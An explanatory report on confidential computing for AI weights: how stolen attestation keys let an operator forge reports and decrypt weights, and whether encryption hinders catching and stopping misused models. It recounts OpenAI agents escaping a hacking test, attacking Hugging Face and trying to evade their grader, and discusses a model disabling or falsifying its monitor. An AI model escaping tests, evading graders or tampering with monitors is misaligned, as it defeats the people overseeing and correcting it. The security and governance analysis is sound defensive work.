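AMD published a bulletin about the original flaw in 2021 and issued updated firmware. In April 2026, it responded to the full attack by saying it saw no need for action, because the attack starts from a vulnerability that was already public. This is a weak answer. AMD can't change the start-up code in chips it has already sold, and an operator can reinstall the old firmware. The 2021 remedy depended on customers seeing the old version in the attestation report and refusing to trust it, but an operator who has the root secret can sign a report that shows a new version.

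Shen and Qin demonstrated the attack only on Milan, and later processors may not share the flaw. But on Milan, an intruder without physical access could carry out the attack remotely through the server's management controller. A model owner with valuable weights should probably refuse to release keys to Milan machines.

### Why one attestation key matters more than one page of memory

A 4-kilobyte page holds about 2,000 weights at two bytes each. A model with 500 gigabytes of weights fills more than 120 million such pages, so a thief who reads one page gets almost none of the model.

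An operator that steals an attestation key can get all of the weights. It already has the encrypted weights on its disks and needs only the data key. It can write a report that describes the approved guest on genuine, up-to-date hardware, sign it with the stolen key and send it to the key service. The signature is valid and the measurement matches, so the key service encrypts the data key with the public key in the report. The operator created that public key and has the matching private key, so it can recover the data key and decrypt the weights on any computer.

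The stolen key can come from a server other than the one that runs the model. Someone could buy a server with the right processor, extract its key at leisure and use it against any model owner who accepts that type of chip. The server that runs the model is untouched, so inspecting it would reveal nothing. The model owner's log would show one more successful key release, much like the one after an ordinary reboot.

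The GPU's own attestation adds little protection. Chuang and colleagues presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. The report was genuine, but nothing reliable tied that GPU to the machine requesting the key. The confidential guest on the CPU is supposed to provide that link, but the researchers had forged its report. They tested this on two applications, one of them a front end for a language model, built with Phala Network's confidential computing toolkit, dstack. Both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. The researchers didn't try to obtain a frontier developer's weights, but a key service that relied on the same evidence would wrongly accept it too.

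Protecting the attestation keys better would not solve the whole problem. The same team also took a private key directly from an enclave on the Secret Network, a blockchain that keeps its contracts confidential. That gave them the master key for the entire network without needing an attestation key. The key to a model's weights, held in a guest's encrypted memory, could be exposed in the same way.

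An operator that has decrypted the weights regains the ability to read and copy the model, restart it and move it anywhere. The model owner can no longer prevent this by disabling a key or letting a lease expire. The operator could already stop the model, because doing so never required reading the guest.

### Whether anyone has read a GPU's memory

These attacks undermined the CPU's protections and the attestation that the GPU depends on. None of them read weights from the memory of an NVIDIA GPU.

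The GPU's memory is harder to reach because it sits in the same sealed package as the processor, with no socket for an interposer. An attacker would have to open the package without destroying the chip and probe the connections inside, which takes much more skill and equipment than fitting a board under a memory module. Gu and colleagues note that NVIDIA does not promise protection against this kind of attack.

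An attacker who gets inside the sealed GPU package might find the weights unencrypted. *CloakLM* (2026) states that Hopper and Blackwell GPUs control access to their memory but store the weights there unencrypted, because encrypting every access would slow the chip too much. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) says the same of the H100 but states that Blackwell's B100 encrypts its memory, though the researchers had no B100 in confidential mode to test. NVIDIA's white paper doesn't settle the matter, since it mentions keys for encrypting "GPU memories" only in passing. Until NVIDIA clarifies whether the memory is encrypted, a model owner should assume that the sealed package is the main physical protection.

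This makes the GPU the part of the server most resistant to physical attack. But an operator has little reason to attack it, because attacking the CPU's attestation is cheaper and exposes the same weights.

### What security standards ask for

RAND's report on securing model weights defines five security levels by the attackers that a company could probably keep out. Level 4 is for standard operations by leading state-backed hacking groups, which RAND pictures as about a hundred professionals with a year and up to $10 million. Level 5 is for the highest-priority operations of the most capable states, with about a thousand people, several years and up to $1 billion. Either group can easily afford equipment that costs less than $1,000, so security against such attacks depends on whether the attacker can get to the server, or can bribe or threaten someone who works there.

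RAND doesn't expect confidential computing to protect the weights on its own. For level 5, it envisioned completely isolated networks and new hardware that would hold the weights and only answer queries. It based this idea on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that banks use to hold cryptographic keys. Current confidential GPUs have a similar purpose, but they sit in servers with ordinary memory slots.

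Pattern Labs and Anthropic later interpreted levels 4 and 5 as requiring a key service inside a TEE. The memory attacks weaken that advice when the operator might be an attacker. A key that stays in a server's encrypted memory for months is the kind of secret that Chuang and colleagues extracted. The key service would be safer from such attacks in a building that the model owner guards, though the owner's staff would remain a risk.

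The EU's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) is voluntary, and developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. For the most capable models, its security measures include using confidential computing "as appropriate" to protect unreleased weights while they are in use, limiting physical access to data centres, and inspecting the sites for unauthorised people and devices. Developers may use other measures that achieve the same aims.

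These two requirements support each other in a data centre that the developer or a trusted supplier guards, because the hardware blocks software attacks while the guards prevent physical tampering. On a customer's own premises, the customer decides who enters the server room, so the Code's physical measures depend on the party that the encryption is supposed to exclude.

### Guards and seals

In their replies, the chip makers leave physical security to whoever runs the building. This is reasonable for a large cloud company, whose data centres have guards and cameras. A technician would normally have to switch the server off to fit an interposer. That would shut down the guest virtual machine, and the model owner would see a new request for the key when it restarted. Restarts are too common for one to prove tampering, but the owner could ask the operator to explain each one before releasing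 the key.

Guards protect the weights from a dishonest technician, but because they work for the operator, they don't protect against an attack ordered by its management or by a government that can compel it.

Tamper-evident racks could help on customers' premises. A seal or sensor would show that someone had opened the server, and the model owner or an independent inspector could check it. But a seal inspected once a month may reveal a theft weeks later, when nobody can recall the copy. A sensor that made the server erase its keys as soon as the case opened would be more useful and bring the server closer to the hardware RAND proposed. Even that sensor would not stop someone from forging reports with a key taken from a different machine.

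### Tying attestation to a known machine

Ordinary attestation doesn't show where a chip is. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that an operator can therefore pass every check while hosting the guest on hardware it can tamper with. Several projects try to fix this by having a trusted organisation vouch for particular machines.

AMD already has a version for cloud companies. It can issue an attestation key to a registered cloud company, which ties the reports to that company's name. Intel's version, Platform Ownership Endorsements, lets a machine's owner sign a certificate for the machine's identification number, but works only with Intel's TEEs. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes the same idea for AMD, Intel and Arm chips together. An organisation signs a certificate for each of its processors, and a remote party compares the number in the certificate with the one in the attestation report.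 If a machine is sold or compromised, the organisation can withdraw its certificate without waiting for the chip maker.

Other designs gather more evidence about the machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* combines the TEE's report with one from the server's TPM, which the cloud company has certified. The Proof of Cloud Alliance, a group of independent organisations, keeps a shared register of chips and their locations. Sakurai notes that its members may have to witness a machine in person and that new entries need a majority vote.

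Sakurai cites speed as one argument for *TEE Anchor*. Its extra check took about 5 milliseconds on Intel chips, compared with 300 to 550 milliseconds for a TPM report. The difference hardly matters when releasing the key to a large model, because loading the weights takes much longer. It matters more who vouches for the machine and whether that party could be the attacker.

All these designs work well against an impostor. Someone who extracts a key from a second-hand server can't pretend to be Google, because the chip's number isn't on Google's list. Forging a report with the stolen key doesn't help, since the chip maker's certificate ties that key to the chip it came from. But Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own machines. If the hospital in the earlier example attacks its own server, the forged reports carry the right number and pass the check.

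A model owner can still gain some protection by listing the exact chips at each customer's site. An attacker then has to tamper with one of the listed machines, which seals and inspections might reveal. This protection is doubtful for AMD's cloud keys on Milan processors because, as Shen and Qin point out, the chip receives those keys over a channel that its ordinary attestation key protects.

### Better memory encryption

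Encryption that produced different bytes at every write would end the dictionary attacks. NVIDIA uses this method on PCIe, where a counter changes the encryption of every message. A connection needs only one counter at each end, but memory would need one for every block and a way to stop an attacker from resetting them, which takes up space and time.

Intel once sold a version of SGX for personal computers that varied the encryption with each write, but its protected memory was limited to 512 megabytes. The server version raised the limit to a terabyte and dropped this protection. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that it can't repair current processors with an update because the encryption is built into the circuits. In 2026, Sakurai considered it unrealistic to wait for a thorough hardware fix.

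Software can make the attacks harder in the meantime. Intel suggests mixing random values into sensitive data and changing them with every write, since fixed values only make the attacker's dictionary longer. This uses more memory and is better suited to a small program that handles keys than to a whole operating system. WireTap also suggests faster memory connections, which are harder to record. TEE.fail has since succeeded on DDR5, which is faster than the DDR4 that WireTap used, so speed alone is unlikely to be enough.

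Until new processors arrive, the security of the weights depends more on where the hardware is than on which chip it uses. A developer can reasonably put a valuable model in the data centre of a supplier it trusts, using confidential computing to defend against intruders and individual employees. If the hardware is in a customer's server room, the developer should assume that a customer willing to break the contract could obtain the weights, and should offer only models whose theft it could tolerate.

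## Does confidentiality make a misused or misbehaving model harder to catch and stop?

Yes, mainly because it makes the problem harder to notice. Confidential computing takes away most of what an operator could learn by looking inside a guest. It also makes further copies of a model harder to trace. It hardly affects the operator's ability to stop a machine that somebody has already identified.

A break-in in July 2026 shows how separate these tasks can be. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a test of their hacking abilities that OpenAI was running with reduced safeguards. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face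 didn't need to see inside the machines that ran the agents, so encrypting those machines' memory would not have delayed the detection. But another victim might have been less alert, and four days is a long time for an attack to continue.

### What a cloud company can learn from the outside

In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) propose that the companies that supply computing power help governments oversee the most advanced AI. The companies would secure their data centres, keep records on large customers, check what those customers report and cut off any that break the rules. Banks already do similar work under anti-money-laundering laws. The idea is attractive because few companies can supply enough chips to train a frontier model, and each typically serves several developers.

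A provider can learn a good deal just from what it bills for. It knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, which sets an upper limit on the customer's calculations:

number of chips × calculations per chip per second × seconds rented

Suppose a customer rents 10,000 chips for 30 days, and each can do 10¹⁵ calculations per second. The customer can do at most 2.6 × 10²⁵ calculations, or about 10²⁵ if the chips run at 40% of their top speed. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations. This customer could not reach that threshold in 30 days with those chips alone. Such thresholds need regular revision because better algorithms let developers train equally capable models with fewer calculations.

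Providers also collect technical data to keep their machines running. Confidential computing hides some of what Heim and colleagues list:

| Information | What it can reveal | Ordinary guest | Confidential guest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware rented and hours used | Whether a large training run is possible | Visible | Visible |
| Power use and traffic between servers | Whether the work looks like training, answering prompts or something else | Visible | Visible |
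| How busy each GPU's processing units and memory are | The same, more precisely | Some providers collect it | Mostly hidden, because confidential mode turns off the performance counters |
| Code, data and weights | What the customer is actually doing | Within reach, but providers' terms normally rule out looking | Hidden |

The loss in the last row is smaller than it seems. Cloud companies normally look at a customer's data only when they have permission, need to keep their systems working, or are compelled by law. Confidential computing therefore removes a power they used in emergencies but leaves most of their routine records intact.

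Those records have limits even for ordinary guests. Heim and colleagues judge it highly feasible for a provider to cut off an account, but they think it could not identify a particular model, or one behaving dangerously, without seeing the customer's code or data.

### Telling training from other work

A regulator that limits large training runs needs to know which customers are training models, and some customers may lie about it. Researchers have built classifiers, programs that sort workloads into types by their technical traces. Heim and colleagues cite one project that reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of AI model. They caution that researchers mostly ran the workloads themselves, on a few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

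Electricity use is a promising clue because confidential mode doesn't hide it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) states that power monitoring alone cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Very fine measurements may do better. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026), Gargiulo and Kulp measured the power draw of a single NVIDIA H200 GPU ten million times a second, recording 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs. Their classifier told training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work apart with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. Training stood out partly because of the step that updates the weights.

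This method needs no cooperation from whoever runs the workload, so an outside inspector could also use it to check an operator. But a large training run uses thousands of GPUs, and the test covered only one at a time. When offences are rare, most alarms are also likely to be false. If a classifier wrongly flagged 3% of innocent workloads, a provider with 10,000 of them would have 300 false alarms to investigate, perhaps to find one hidden training run.

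Some customers will disguise their work. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) tests a classifier that uses readings from NVML, NVIDIA's monitoring interface, on 152 workloads, including 59 training programs disguised as inference or non-AI work. An earlier project, WAVE, used detailed GPU counters to identify inference workloads with 87% to 93% accuracy, but with an overhead of 1,200% to 5,300%.

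Neither method suits the operator of a confidential guest, because confidential mode turns off the counters and the NVML readings would have to come from software that the customer controls. Gargiulo and Kulp warn that a customer could fake such readings or replay old ones. However, a training program disguised as something else usually runs less efficiently, and that alone may deter some developers when a run costs tens of millions of dollars.

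### Noticing misuse of a running model

Knowing a workload's type reveals little about its purpose. A model that writes fraudulent emails uses a GPU in much the same way as one that answers a shop's customers. Somebody has to see the prompts, the answers or their effects to notice the fraud.

When an AI developer runs its own model in a confidential guest, its software inside the guest handles the prompts and can screen them as usual. Confidentiality keeps only the operator from seeing the prompts, and the operator normally wasn't looking at them anyway. A copy on a customer's own server is harder to oversee because the prompts stay with the customer and NVIDIA's standard design keeps the customer's operational logs from the model owner. The Pentagon's version of Claude allowed even less oversight, since its monitor scored prompts for risk but Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

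The most troubling customer is one who rents confidential GPUs to run a stolen model, or a freely downloadable one with its safeguards removed. That customer controls everything inside the guest, and no honest party can see the prompts. The operator could examine an ordinary guest's memory after a complaint or a court order, but with a confidential guest it has only what it can observe from outside and whatever explanation the customer chooses to give. Confidentiality therefore removes the most oversight when only the operator could have inspected the customer's activity.

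### The case against reading customers' work

An operator could avoid this loss by refusing to host confidential guests or by requiring access to their contents. Heim and colleagues want providers to do more oversight, but they reject direct access to customers' code and data. Access meant to prevent misuse could enable it, because an intruder who broke into the operator's systems could steal any weights its staff could read.

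Governments might also abuse such a power. Heim and colleagues point to a Chinese law that requires companies to assist intelligence work, and to US orders in 2022 that compelled Microsoft to give access to at least 42,000 accounts. Foreign customers would have good reason to avoid a provider that another government could use to search their data. A provider that can't read a customer's memory can't hand over its contents, even if a government orders it to.

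Some providers may also prefer not to find problems. Several leading AI developers run their own data centres or have close financial ties to the companies that do. Developers and providers both gain from rapid progress, and Heim and colleagues warn that this gives them unusually strong reasons to collude on false reports. They suggest outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection in such cases.

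These objections are strong against routine inspection of customers' data but much weaker against identity checks, because knowing who rents 10,000 GPUs reveals nothing about the weights. Heim and colleagues would limit the closest checks to the few companies that use enough computing power for frontier AI. This protects ordinary customers' privacy but would miss a criminal who rents eight GPUs to run a finished model, which takes far fewer chips than training one.

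### A monitor inside the guest

Some researchers propose a middle way, in which a program inside the TEE reports only facts that everyone has agreed to share. Heim and colleagues suggest that a developer could use this to prove that it had run a particular safety test, or had not trained on a particular dataset, without revealing anything else. The same approach could watch a model in use. Combined with key release, it might work like this:

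1. The parties agree on a monitoring program and on exactly what it may report, for example how many prompts a filter flagged as attempts to make a weapon.
2. Each party examines the monitor's source code and works out the expected measurement.
3. The operator starts a guest that contains the monitor and the software for running the model. The measurement covers both.
4. The key service checks the attestation and releases the key to the weights only if the monitor is present. A regulator can check the same evidence.
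5. The monitor signs its reports with a key created inside the guest. The attestation ties that key to the measured code.
6. If a report raises an alarm, or reports stop arriving, the parties do what they agreed beforehand, such as pausing the guest.

Everyone whose secrets or safety depend on the monitor has to approve its code. The model owner needs to know that the monitor can't leak the weights, and the data owner needs to know that it can't leak the prompts. The regulator or operator needs to know that its reports are true and that the customer can't block them. They all have to approve every update too, including urgent fixes.

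A strict limit on the size of reports would protect the weights well, as long as the monitor cannot read the key to them. At 100 bytes an hour, a malicious monitor would need more than half a million years to send out 500 gigabytes of weights, but the key is typically only 32 bytes long and would fit in one report. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) makes the general point that giving a monitor more access increases the risk of a leak and gives attackers more openings.

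Even a monitor that reports accurately would miss a lot. It catches only what its developers thought to look for, and a careful criminal can split a harmful task into requests that each look innocent. It also covers only the guest it runs in, so a customer could run permitted work there and forbidden work somewhere else. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* notes that a trusted report from one chip may give auditors too little information about a model that uses many GPUs.

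Like any scanner inside a guest, the monitor is vulnerable to an intruder who takes over the guest's operating system. A capable model that can run programs in its own guest might also switch the monitor off or make it send falsely reassuring reports. This concern has some basis, since the OpenAI agents in the July incident tried to evade the automated scorer grading them. Running the monitor in a separate guest or at a higher privilege level, as *00SEVen* does with its inspection agent, would make it harder to reach. Neither measure helps if the operator is the suspect and has extracted an attestation key, because it could then forge the reports.

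*Attestable Audits* (2025) runs safety benchmarks (standard tests of a model's behaviour) inside a TEE. Auditors and users can verify the results without seeing the weights or the test data, if they trust the hardware maker. The results don't show how people use the model afterwards.

Attested inference lets an outsider confirm that a particular model produced a particular answer inside a particular TEE. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes it as the foundation for several other checks, but found that none of the four AI vendors it examined offered it through the interfaces their customers use. Google sells confidential virtual machines but doesn't offer attested inference for Gemini through Vertex AI, and Anthropic and OpenAI don't document it. Apple's Private Cloud Compute uses attestation, but not to report on how people use the model. An agreed monitor on a commercial frontier model would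 need both attested inference and an agreement among parties who have little practice in making one.

### Finding the other copies

An investigation often begins with the victim's logs, which show the internet addresses the attack came from. If an address belongs to a cloud company, the company can match it to a guest and the account that pays for that guest. Confidentiality doesn't interfere with this, because the operator still carries the guest's traffic. An attacker can hide the guest's address by routing traffic through other machines, but that works equally well without a TEE.

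Confidentiality makes it harder for the operator to search for further copies of the model. The operator could scan the memory of ordinary guests for the same program or weights, but with confidential guests it can only compare the starting code. This finds copies that an attacker launched from identical files, but misses any whose code differs even slightly. The comparison may not identify the model at all, because the weights usually arrive after the guest starts. Matches may also include many innocent customers who start their guests from the same standard software.

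The search is even harder when several operators are involved. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) advises inspectors to assume that one actor may be coordinating many apparently unrelated cloud customers. Heim and colleagues compare this to a money launderer splitting a large payment into small ones.

It would be fairly hard for a developer to avoid a government's reporting threshold by splitting a training run among providers. A new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the threshold is set just above current models, the developer would have to spread its next training run over more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each. Few providers have that much capacity, and training across them would be slow. Splitting is easier when running a finished model, because a copy that fits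 on one server can work alone, and its owner can put the next copy with any other provider.

Providers could share information about suspicious customers, although commercial secrecy and competition law complicate this. They also need to know who their customers are, but people can give false names and addresses, and AI tools have made convincing fake identity documents easier to produce.

A rogue AI that copied itself from machine to machine could be very hard or effectively impossible to track down, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025). The paper suggests strict identity checks at services the AI might need, including cloud companies, online banks and freelance hiring sites. These checks would work whether or not the AI ran in a TEE, because they apply to its dealings with the outside world.

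### Stopping many copies

An operator can shut down a confidential guest without reading it, but the activity the guest was part of may continue. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes between stopping a component and stopping the wider process, which may span several organisations and may already have produced results that other people have acted on.

An AI agent is often a program on one company's server that repeatedly calls a model on another's. Perez lists six places where somebody could interrupt it. Confidentiality makes a difference at only some of them:

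| Where to interrupt | Who usually controls it | What limits the effect | What confidentiality changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | Model provider | Other systems may still carry out earlier instructions | The operator can't block chosen outputs |
| The agent's access to tools and services | The company using the agent | The agent may find another tool | Little, since the operator can still block connections |
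| The server that runs the agent's program | The company using the agent, or a cloud operator | Someone can start the program elsewhere | The operator can still stop it |
| The servers that run the model | Model provider | The agent's program keeps running | The operator can still stop them, if it knows which they are |
| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | Export controls govern who buys chips, not how they run | Nothing |
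| The power supply | Electricity company or data centre | Messages and payments already sent remain | Nothing |

Shutting down a misused model can also cut off users who did nothing wrong. A single guest may serve dozens of users at once. The model owner's software can block one account without interrupting the others, but the operator can't tell which encrypted request belongs to the offender, so it has to stop the service for everyone on that guest or ask the model owner for help. The operator can at least end only that guest and leave the host's other tenants running, whereas cutting the power would stop them all.

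In June 2026, a US government order barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's most capable models. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and access was not fully restored until 1 July. Confidential computing played no part in this, but an operator that cannot see individual users may likewise have to cut off everyone to stop some of them.

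If copies run with several operators who act one after another, whoever is behind the copies can start replacements. A sensible plan would be to withhold any keys that a new copy would need, then cut the network connections of all known copies at an agreed moment. The operators could pause the guests at first and destroy them later. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) supports this order, since it holds that containing an out-of-control AI means ending its capacity to operate freely, locally and globally, and does not require destroying every copy at once.

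Cooperation on this scale may depend on goodwill. Perez recalls the Conficker worm, a malicious program that began spreading between computers in November 2008. Antivirus companies, internet service providers and the organisations that manage domain names worked together to contain it. One participant later said the group "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do".

Confidential computing can make a coordinated stop of licensed copies easier. With key leases, the model owner can stop every licensed copy by refusing to renew the leases, without asking each operator. This doesn't work for stolen weights that a thief has decrypted, or for models that anyone can download.

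*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* describes shutting down an AI that is confined to data centres as technically fairly simple. It is unclear whether anyone could shut down an AI that had spread widely to personal computers. The paper lists switching off parts of the electricity grid among the last resorts that need more research, which suggests how much harm a late response could cause.

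In public experiments, developers have given AI agents sole control of their own credentials inside a TEE, so that no person could take over the agents' accounts. The operator can still shut down an agent running this way, but Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that agents combined with cryptocurrency and decentralised systems could become "unstoppable".

### Who has the authority to order a stop

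The technical ability to stop a model is of limited use if nobody has the right or the duty to use it. Perez studied 1,213 incidents of harm from a public database of AI failures and found that in 972 of them, about 80%, nobody stopped the system. In the other 241, a cloud company or online platform cut the system off in 34 cases, and an automatic cut-off in the system itself stopped it in only 32.

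In 632 of the unstopped cases, Perez judged that a stop had been possible in principle but that either legal or institutional authority (506 cases) or technology (126 cases) was missing. For agents, technology was usually what was missing (30 of 35 cases).

These figures are rough. Two language models did most of the sorting, and they agreed on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60% of cases. Perez also counted deepfakes and similar content as legal gaps, which raised the number of legal gaps. Even so, the small group of agent cases suggests that new legal powers won't be enough for agents unless somebody also has a working way to stop them, such as an operator's power to shut down a guest.

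The law makes little use of that power. Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found that seven contained binding stop requirements. None of the requirements in force covered the servers a model runs on, the chips inside them or the power supply.

In 2024, California came close to requiring developers to be able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training a large model. The requirement was in the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047). According to Perez, the shutdown would have covered the training run, the model and every version of it under the developer's control. The developer would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

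A separate section of SB 1047 would have also required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model. A California Assembly committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill lists this requirement among its know-your-customer rules. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024. An operator of confidential guests could have met the requirement with the powers it already has, though it might have needed billing and power data to work out which guests were training a model.

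Later state laws require less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make developers report serious safety incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but neither law gives anyone authority to interrupt the model.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar, and companies that use such a system must suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk. The European Commission can also make the provider of a general-purpose model restrict or withdraw it, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These duties fall on the companies that supply or use the AI, and a cloud company that only rents out the servers has no matching duty to stop it.

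### The bills in Congress

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the House of Representatives two days after OpenAI disclosed the July breach, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that it would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. A company that defied an emergency order could face fines of $20 million a day. In late November 2026 the bill was still in committee.

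The order would go to the company that operates the AI system. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the stop itself and the government would get no direct access to its servers. The company would also have to preserve the weights and its operational records, which an abrupt stop could partly destroy. Perez notes that the bill doesn't address compute providers.

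This could cause confusion when one company develops a model and another runs it. For example, unless the bill treated AWS as the operator of Claude on Amazon Bedrock, an order to Anthropic would be useful only if AWS acted on it. The bill's wording might also exclude the breach that prompted it. The bill covers systems offered to outside customers and incidents outside structured testing, but the breach began in a test of a model that OpenAI hadn't released.

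The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would, as introduced, bar states from placing new obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States could probably still require compute providers to be able to shut down a customer's machines, since that seems to fall outside those areas. One of the bill's sponsors has since proposed keeping state laws that give more protection.

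Critics doubt that a government shutdown power would help. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, says the government is very unlikely to be able to use the bill to deal with cyber intrusions immediately. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety. The point about speed is convincing for the first minutes of an attack, when the victim and the operators have to act on their own, but less so for an incident that lasts days and involves a company unwilling to stop.

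Perez would go further than the bill and let a supervising agency give emergency orders to compute providers, services that host models and the gateways that connect agents to their tools. The agency could use this power only to prevent serious and imminent harm. Each order would name the activity to stop, give reasons, set conditions for resuming the activity and expire after a short time unless renewed. The companies would also need a plan for acting together, agreed before deployment. An operator hosting confidential guests could act on an order that names an account, guest or network address, but it couldn't obey one to stop "requests for malware" because it can't see the requests.
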